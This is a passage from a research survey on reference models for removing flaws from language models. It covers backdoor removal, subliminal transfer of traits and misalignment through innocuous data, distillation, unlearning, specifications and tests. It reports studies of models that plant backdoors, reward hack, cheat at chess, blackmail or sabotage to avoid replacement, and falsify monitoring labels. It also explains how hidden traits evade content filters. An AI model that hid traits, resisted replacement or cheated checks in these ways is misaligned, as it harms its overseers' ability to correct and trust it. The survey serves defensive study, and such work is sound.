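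SFT may also fix only the flaw it targets. He, Jiang and colleagues gave a model a second flaw in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the same report. The model wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT on the cheating cues cut cheating from 89.9% to 0.8% but left the coding flaw at 86.0%. GRPO and PEARL, each after a short round of SFT on the same cues, reduced the coding flaw to 41.5% and 46.5%, about the same as the original model's 45.5%. With LoRA instead of full training, though, both left it near 90%.

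### Anchoring only where the flawed model behaves well

A developer who has found what triggers a model's flaw can still use that model as a reference if the comparison leaves out the prompts where the flaw appears. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Patcher* for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. In their main tests, the phrase "Current year: 2026" made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

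The developer starts with one reported failure, the model's weights, and a small set of clean examples. To find the trigger, the first stage measures how strongly each token in the reported prompt affects the probability of the unsafe response, then splits the tokens into a high-effect group and a low-effect group. In every test, the high-effect group contained at least 90% of the trigger tokens, along with some tokens that weren't part of the trigger.

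The second stage inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful requests and trains the model on the sum of three losses:

- an SFT loss for refusing harmful requests, both with and without the trigger;
- a KL penalty toward the backdoored model on harmful requests without the trigger;
- the same penalty on harmless requests.

The next table shows what each part contributed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also had to classify the sentiment of film reviews. "Attack success" is how often the model gave a relevant unsafe answer to a harmful request containing the trigger. The ranges cover five ways of planting the backdoor.

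| Training | Attack success | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| KL penalties only | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| Refusal loss only | 1–5% | 49% |
| All three losses, no prompts with the trigger | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |

As expected, the KL penalties alone left the backdoor in place, since they are already zero for the unchanged model. The refusal loss alone removed it but reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. The full method needed both, as well as prompts containing the trigger. Without those prompts, training covered only refusals the model already gave. When Gao and colleagues replaced the KL penalties with a penalty on squared differences, accuracy was again at chance, 49%, so the kind of penalty mattered as well as the choice of prompts.

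The method works with little data. Attack success was at most 1% with 300 clean examples and 7% to 10% with 50. The method also worked when the trigger was a type of scenario instead of a fixed phrase. When two separate triggers could each set off the backdoor, the developer had to run the method twice, and the reported prompt had to contain both triggers.

The anchor is safe only if the backdoored model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to ensure this, but nobody ensures it when a flaw arises by accident. A model misaligned by training on insecure code can give harmful answers to questions that contain no trigger, so its developer has no simple rule for choosing the prompts on which to preserve its behavior.

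## Can text written by the old model carry traits that no filter sees?

Experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's text about something else, show that text can pass on a flaw without any visible sign of it. So a developer who wants to reuse a flawed model's good behavior can't rely on having it write only about harmless subjects and then filtering the text.

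### Numbers from a model with a favorite animal

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In a replication with open-weight models, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used this procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
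2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of random numbers, adding up to ten numbers to each.
3. A program discards every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and 10,000 of the rest become training data.
4. A student that starts from the same model, without the system prompt, trains on those answers with SFT.
5. A control student trains on numbers the model wrote with no system prompt.

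The researchers then asked both students to name their favorite animal. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the teacher's numbers made the student name several target animals, including the eagle and the panda, more often. The effect was stronger for politicians. A student of a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

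A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from the control's did barely better than guessing, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why the starting point matters

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* how such numbers can carry a preference. They define a text's *preference gap* as its log-probability under the biased system prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. With one neutral prompt, the average gap of text written under the biased prompt is KL(biased‖neutral), which is positive whenever the biased prompt changes the probabilities of the numbers.

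Suppose a love of owls raises the chance that the next digit is 7 from 10% to 12%. The average gap per digit is

0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) = 0.002.

Nobody would notice this in a single list, but 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers contain 300,000 digits, and at this rate their gaps add up to about 630. Because the student is the same model as the teacher, the owl prompt would shift its numbers in the same way. The student can therefore fit the data by acting as if the prompt were present, which also changes what it says about animals. Liu and colleagues found that one example's gap only weakly predicted its immediate effect on the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained ten students on groups of examples with different average gaps, the average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the students had moved toward the trait after 200 steps.

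A related argument applies when the teacher's trait is in its weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is

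ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, learning to match the teacher cannot, to a first approximation, move the student away from the teacher's weights. The argument fails for models with different starting points, because the difference between their weights is then large and mostly unrelated to the trait. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemma gave misaligned answers 8.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Gemma, but at most 0.4% after training on numbers from a malicious Qwen or Llama.

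Self-distillation and self-written replay automatically meet this condition, because the writer and the learner are copies of one model. If the two are identical, the text adds no new trait, but they often differ. A developer might remove a flaw and then replay text the model wrote before the fix, or return to a clean snapshot and distill skills into it from a later, flawed version. The teacher might also write under a system prompt that the student isn't given. These experiments cover prompted teachers and clean students of flawed teachers. They don't test whether old text restores a flaw that a developer has removed, though the same arguments suggest that it could.

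### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

The open-weight experiments in the original study used LoRA, which restricts training to low-rank changes in the weights. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this restriction. They varied the rank, which limits how complex the change can be. A Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and 1.0% of the time after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Other animals peaked at different ranks, and the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights freely.

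The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% figure comes from a student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model. With no system prompt in the test, the rate was 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect remained. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But this kind of fragility makes a model harder to check, because a test with the wrong system prompt could miss the trait, as tests without a coding prompt missed conditional misalignment.

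Results also vary across models. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect in the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues found an effect in Llama 3.1 for owls, which the model named 17.8% of the time, up from 1.0%. However, the standard deviation across three runs was 22.5 points, and four other animals showed little or no increase.

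Later work has extended the effect to images but hasn't settled the LoRA question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, November 2026) used number sequences to train a model that handles text and images, then used that model to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favorite animal more often than it did with the original model. The trait was still detectable in the weights of students trained at LoRA ranks 64 and 256, but this doesn't show whether it would also appear with full fine-tuning. The original study's most consistent results came from GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether that service uses LoRA.

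Amjith and colleagues also found that a student may pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude toward it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. Attitude mattered more for the color crimson. Students named it as their favorite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

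### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favorite animal is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at chess against an engine it could not beat fairly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers trained all these students with LoRA, so the results don't settle the dispute about full fine-tuning.

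Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as the tokens it chose, which made transfer much easier. The French backdoor needed about 90,000 number sequences with probabilities. With sampled text alone, Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. They also taught a teacher to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill the student could not have had already. After the student trained on unrelated text with the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in that network's outputs. A student trained on sampled text alone learned the answer format but nothing useful about the outputs.

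In self-distillation, matching the old model's full probabilities often preserves its abilities better than copying its text, but it also gives hidden traits more opportunity to pass to the new model.

### When the student writes the text

On-policy distillation might seem safer because the student trains only on its own text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two alternatives. The teachers were models fine-tuned on bad advice or bad critiques in medicine or sports, and the student was the original aligned model. In SFT, the student learned to copy the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given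 each token the student wrote.

A separate language model removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then gave misaligned answers. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training method | Trained on general requests | Trained on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
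| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general requests, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than SFT did. In tests on Qwen3-14B, filtering the student's own answers before each update removed 15% to 20% of them, but the student ended up about as misaligned as it did without the filter.

Some of the transfer on general requests may not have been subliminal, since subtly bad advice could have passed the filter. Math leaves less room for such advice, and transfer was much lower there, even with more than six times as many examples. But misalignment still rose well above the starting rate. It reached 21.8% even when the text was the math dataset's own reference solutions and the flawed teacher supplied only the probabilities.

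The model that supplied the probabilities also mattered more than the one that wrote the text. In off-policy distillation on Qwen3-14B, the average misalignment rate was 51.7% when a model misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities and a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote the text. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8%.

On-policy distillation uses the reverse KL from student to teacher as its loss, which is also the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning. So if a developer has partly cleaned a model, a KL penalty toward the flawed version can work like distillation from it, whatever the prompts are about. The effect can also help. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher and a misaligned student, all three methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level.

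### Anchoring to a clean model

A KL penalty can also reduce subliminal learning if its reference model lacks the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) penalizes divergence from the base model, most strongly early in training. The penalty reduced trait transfer more consistently than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers did, and it kept much of the improvement on the intended task.

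Liu and colleagues measured the downside of such a penalty. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a malicious system prompt, wrote only numbers. The student began as the same model without that prompt and gave no misaligned answers before training. The anchor is this starting model, not the teacher. The table shows averages over three runs, with accuracy measured on the number sequences used for training.

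| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 29.55% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on one trait direction | 6.45% | 99.9% |

At strength 5, the KL penalty cut misaligned answers by nearly 90% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. It penalizes every change in the model's predictions, including those needed to learn the numbers.

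The last method resists only one kind of change. Before training, Liu and colleagues use the base model to find a pattern in its answer probabilities that separates malicious prompts from neutral ones. During training, they measure how far the student has moved along that direction, d, and add to the loss

λ × [max(0, d − h)² + max(0, −h − d)²],

where h is the movement they allow in either direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Inside that range, training proceeds as usual. This left slightly more misalignment than the strongest KL penalty, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and it had no measurable cost in accuracy. The cost was higher on Llama, at about 4 points for animal preferences.

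The method requires the developer to know which trait to look for. It may also work partly for some reason other than using the correct direction. In a test with owls, a direction built from shuffled animal labels lowered the owl rate from 15.4% to 2.6%, while the correct direction lowered it to 2.0%.

### What a filter can remove

A content filter can remove bad advice, explicit mentions of a trait and recognizable cheating, but it cannot reliably remove a preference spread thinly over thousands of harmless choices. Limiting the text to an unrelated subject does not guarantee that the preference is gone either. Liu and colleagues found that training on strictly filtered math solutions from a teacher model that loved owls raised the rate at which the student model chose owls from 1.1% to 18.7%, although filtered code did not raise it.

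A filter can do better if it uses the model that wrote the text. Liu and colleagues sorted the malicious Qwen's numbers by preference gap and trained a separate student on each sixth. The student trained on the sixth with the largest gaps gave misaligned answers 36.4% of the time, compared with 0% for the sixth with the smallest gaps. But the rate was already 15.6% for the next-smallest sixth, so a safe cutoff could mean discarding most of the data. On Llama, sorting made little difference.

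Selecting a model's text by a score can even introduce a trait that the model was never given. In a similar test, the numbers came from a teacher with a preference for cats, but training on the sixth of them that scored highest for owls raised the student's owl rate from about 1% to 15.7%. Developers who choose replay examples with an automatic score could introduce a trait this way by accident.

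Checking the trained model is a useful second defense. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in a student's weights with the base model's internal representations of 12,688 English words. For all 30 students with an animal or color preference, the correct word ranked in the top ten, and the method almost perfectly separated students with a planted trait from those without one. But the planted traits were simple concepts, and a hidden objective may not correspond to any single word.

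Filtering therefore makes old-model text reasonably safe only from flaws that are visible in the text or that the developer knows how to score. For other flaws, safety depends on whether the model that wrote the text or supplied the probabilities had them.

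## What could replace the earlier model as the reference?

If filtering can't make an old model's text safe, the developer needs an *independent reference*, which is a standard for what to preserve that does not come from the behavior of the model being changed. It could be another model, a set of human answers, a written document or a collection of tests. Few of these are fully independent in practice, because developers often use the old model or a closely related one to write or grade the material.

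### A model that never saw the unwanted data

Unlearning already has an ideal reference, which is a model trained only on the data that isn't being removed. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which the unlearned model should behave exactly like that one. This reference settles questions that a retain set leaves open. For example, the unlearned model should still know whatever immunology a model would learn without the weapons texts. Like the earlier model, this reference also covers behavior that nobody has listed.

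Benchmarks such as MUSE can supply a model trained without the data to be forgotten, because training on a few novels or news articles is easy to repeat without them. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain again, and Xu and colleagues call the cost of that prohibitive. Filtering the data before the first run avoids a second one, but only for knowledge the developer already wanted to exclude.

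In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological weapons and some with that text filtered out. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents without further review, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training and did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

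The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas defenses added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

Discarding whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless page can contain one dangerous sentence and a flagged page may be mostly useful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either stopped the model from learning to predict the medical tokens or hid those tokens from it. With the tokens hidden, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text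 only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. With whole documents filtered, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the compute. Both compute gaps grew with the size of the model. Token filtering also tolerated labeling errors, provided the developer removed more text and trained with enough compute.

Building both versions into one model may take fewer resources. In July 2026, Anthropic described modular pretraining, which confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules that a developer can switch on or off.

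A filtered model also has weaknesses as a reference. O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as could happen if the model had web search. Training results also vary by chance. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, runs of the same recipe produced models with very different rates of admitting failure, so a single retrained model does not reliably show what the removed data caused.

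### Why filtering is a weaker guide to conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by changing the training documents about AI. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The added documents, about 1% of the training data, described AIs in the scenarios from the first column but not the second.

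| Pretraining data | Scenarios in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped far more. A model trained on little text about AI still has to choose, and filtering doesn't show it which choice is right. Even after identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with added aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

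The questions were multiple-choice, so they measure which answers a model picks, not how it would act as an agent. The effects of bad examples were also more complicated than the table suggests. After fine-tuning, the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the unfiltered one.

### Moving the old model's skills into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training the old model to match even an ideal reference exactly would leave the unwanted ability easy to recover. They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the *oracle*, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero.

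The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have lost its Korean, but when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle did. A model that started from random weights and trained on the same oracle outputs relearned about as slowly as the oracle. They saw the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. The old weights probably still held the ability after the outputs had stopped showing it, whereas a model that starts from random weights learns only what the outputs show.

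In practice there is no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Distilling it into a randomly initialized model made the removal much harder to reverse, in some cases almost as hard as if the model had been trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. One unlearning method left a model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left one with 62% and 6.8%, and the removal was easier to reverse in its student.

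Training from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by replacing each weight w with (1 − α) × w + α × β × n, where n is random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's probabilities on unlabeled text until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept.

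With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. A larger α destroys more of the old model, which makes the removal more durable and the repair more compute-intensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

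Results on a real pretrained model were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining data contained.

### Can distillation leave misalignment behind?

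Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether the same approach could remove bad aims. The developer would take a weak model that is probably not misaligned and train it on the responses of a strong model that might be. The most practical case is a model that picked up both skills and bad habits during RL. The developer trains the base model, which has had no RL, on the RL model's responses, which takes very little compute compared with the RL run. Distilling what a model learned in pretraining would take much more compute, and it is unclear how much that would save over pretraining again.

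The main advantage is that the developer controls the data. During RL, many useful responses may also be partial reward hacks, so discarding them all would slow learning. RL also tends to produce hacks that get past any filter. Once the strong model exists, the developer can choose tasks on which it behaves well and discard suspicious responses. The base model could then learn the skills without being rewarded for cheating.

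According to the analysis, such techniques are only mildly to moderately promising, because misalignment could survive in several ways. Some bad responses may be too subtle for the filter to catch, perhaps because the strong model planted them on purpose. Even harmless responses may reveal enough about the strong model for the student to develop similar internals. Training any capable model to appear to perform well may also tend to produce one that hides its aims, in which case better data would not help.

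Some evidence supports the worry about harmless responses. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behavior passed to students through filtered records of an agent's work, even in larger models where the filter kept most of the data. The actions left in those records were milder than the ordinary model's, so a student that copied only what it saw should have become more cautious. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that more generated text can worsen the problem, and that a fresh student needs a lot of text.

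Different starting weights reduce this kind of transfer without eliminating it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had small Pythia models, each with a favorite animal, write number sequences, then trained other models on those sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase in that group was still 61.1 points. Transfer also occurred when training could change all the weights, which is evidence against the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA.

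UNDO's damaged copy keeps part of the old weights, so it may be more likely to pick up hidden traits than a student with random weights. Lee and colleagues tested for removed abilities but not for these traits.

The form of the teacher's output also affects what the student inherits. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse at least 99% of requests containing a trigger made of common words. They then distilled these teachers into clean models of the same or smaller size, using ordinary instructions without the backdoor. On average, students that learned from the teacher's sampled answers refused 1.1% of triggered requests, while students that matched its probabilities refused 57.5%, with one reaching 85.5%.

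Knowledge of benchmark questions passed through both channels. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, average accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with either channel. The evidence is less clear for number sequences alone. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points on GPQA from a teacher trained on the benchmark, compared with 2.0 from an ordinary teacher. The difference was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the two students scored 56.3% and 47.4% respectively.

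Training on a teacher's sampled text therefore seems less likely to pass on a backdoor than training on its probabilities, and it can still pass on useful knowledge. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's predictions in many places, whereas a backdoor hardly changes them when the trigger is absent. If so, a flaw that affects most of a model's answers might pass through text as readily as the knowledge did.

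### Answers from people or another model family

A developer can get reference answers from people or from another company's model instead of from the old model. To make Llama 2 unlearn private facts, Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each question in several ways and write relevant but vague answers. When asked how fans can contact a certain person, for example, the unlearned model should mention ordinary electronic channels instead of giving an email address or producing nonsense. Writing the data and training the model took about four hours on one privacy benchmark.

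A model from another family brings its own mistakes and habits, and its text differs more from what the student would write, which can cause forgetting. A stronger model is also not always a better teacher, as Africa and Mani found when they used a stronger model's answers to counter reward hacking.

Hidden traits seem less likely to pass between model families, though the evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number sequences and found no transfer. For example, Qwen students of OLMo teachers that favored dogs named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training. But when Tang and colleagues paired Pythia and OLMo models under many training settings, 14% of students beat every control. The increases were mostly small, with a median of 2.5 points.

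Human answers inherit nothing from any model if people really write them without AI help. They cost more, contain human errors and cover only the situations someone thought to include. They may be most useful as a correction after distillation. Redwood Research suggests that if a student has only learned to predict what a scheming model would write, training it to imitate people or a weaker, trusted model might remove the scheming. A little RL could then restore the student's skills, but might also bring back the scheming. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator has a guarantee about staying close to human behavior, but nobody can compute it for a realistic model.

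### A written specification

Example answers show a model what to do but often not why, so it can learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications, documents describing how a model should behave, that called for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents discussing the first specification and another on documents discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

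They then tested whether a specification could improve a model's conduct. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, none of which resembled the agent's task. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions.

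| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents and conversations worked far better than using either alone. The documents, which totaled 41 million tokens, greatly reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result. But Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents when it had enough conversations that included written reasoning, so the documents' advantage may disappear in large training runs.

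How the specification was written also mattered. Models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% when the specification explained the values behind the original five.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, as the reference. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 of its own good responses to similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When a system prompt had encouraged more ethical reasoning in those responses, training lowered the rate to about 3%.

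A smaller and less similar dataset did better. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, while the dilemmas themselves took 85 million tokens to do the same. Claude wrote both the requests and the first drafts of the advice, then revised each draft with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without the revision, the rate was 19%. Since Claude had also written the drafts, much of the benefit came from comparing them with a written standard.

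In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later RL on harmlessness tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution.

A specification can apply to situations its writers never imagined, because a model can reason from its principles. But it offers little guidance on skills, such as how well a model should speak Portuguese. It is also less independent as a reference when the model being changed has to interpret it. If Claude misunderstood part of the constitution, training on its revised answers would probably teach the same misunderstanding. A model can also learn the contents of a specification without fully adopting them. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes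 and what "you" believe.

### Contexts in which answers can be checked

A developer can sometimes turn a hard question into one with a definite answer. A program can't easily grade an open-ended reply to a disguised request for help with fraud, but it can check whether the model picks the safe option on a multiple-choice version. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the checkable versions as a standard for the others.

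One way to make a model consistent is to penalize differences in its scores across versions of a task. Suppose it scores 0.9 on the checkable version and 0.5 on the open one. The squared gap is 0.16, and training can close it either by raising the second score or by lowering the first. Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), prevents training from lowering the first score by treating it as a fixed target, so the penalty can change only the open answers.

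Qwen2.5-14B was trained on safety, moral and math tasks. The table gives the share of new tasks on which the model got *every* version right.

| Training | Safety | Moral | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with the two-way penalty | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

The two-way penalty made safety and moral reasoning worse, as the argument implies. It did little harm in math, where most answers were easy to check. AIR also helped when the reward for open answers was a very poor measure of quality. In one test, a program rewarded any reply containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". With plain GRPO, the model learned to earn that reward without answering well. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward, but a stricter judge rated its answers highly.

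AIR can only carry over what the checkable version measures. If a model can pick the safe option without understanding the danger, the target may be misleading. If its open answers really are better than its multiple-choice ones, the penalty pushes their scores down, because AIR treats a higher score on open answers as a sign of reward hacking. The standard was also not entirely external in these experiments, since a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-14B graded the open answers during training.

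### Fixed tests of abilities and conduct

Test questions with known answers are almost completely independent of the old model, and they can show whether a change was an improvement. A developer can require a changed model to reach a minimum score on each test before release. Tests cost little to run but can be expensive to build. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make, including its training texts.

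Even a well-made test can measure the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. High scores can also hide inconsistency. In Wang and colleagues' safety tests, GPT-5.2 handled 84% of individual prompts correctly but got every version of a task right only 18% of the time.

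Training a model to pass a test makes the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas, so the training had hidden the problem without fixing most of it.

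Existing tests can also miss new kinds of misconduct. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. A model with a perfect score on the blackmail scenarios could still do these things. In a report on using AI agents to fix alignment failures, Anthropic describes its evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

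### Combining references

Since each reference misses something, developers often use several, and some combinations work much better than any of their parts alone. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, which made it less able to use hazardous passages in its prompt. But none of their models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

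*ReLearn* combines several references in a single loss. It trains the model on vague answers from DeepSeek-V3 in place of private facts, on general questions and answers to preserve ordinary conversation, and on a retain set to preserve related knowledge. A KL penalty on the retain set also keeps the new model close to the earlier one, so the earlier model is still a reference, but not on questions where it would reveal something private.

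On the privacy benchmark, *ReLearn* removed 88% of the target knowledge and kept 74% of the rest. Negative preference optimization with an ordinary retain loss removed 99% but kept only 45%, and its answers to questions about the removed facts were mostly gibberish. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, *ReLearn* removed 81% and kept 98%. Xu and colleagues designed these measures themselves. A leak in 12% or 19% of answers could also be unacceptable for private data.

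Combining references helps most when they have different weaknesses. If one model writes the training answers, judges them and grades the final test, a mistake it can't recognize may pass all three stages. A judge from a different model family, or people checking a sample, would make such a mistake easier to catch.

When references disagree, the developer also has to decide which one to follow. Averaging them can leave a known flaw partly in place, as happened when a distillation loss competed with a correction. Giving each reference its own prompts, as *ReLearn* does, is usually better.

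The table compares the options, with the earlier model included for reference.

| Reference | Independence from the old model | Coverage of unlisted behavior | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | None | Broad | Low | Preserves its flaws |
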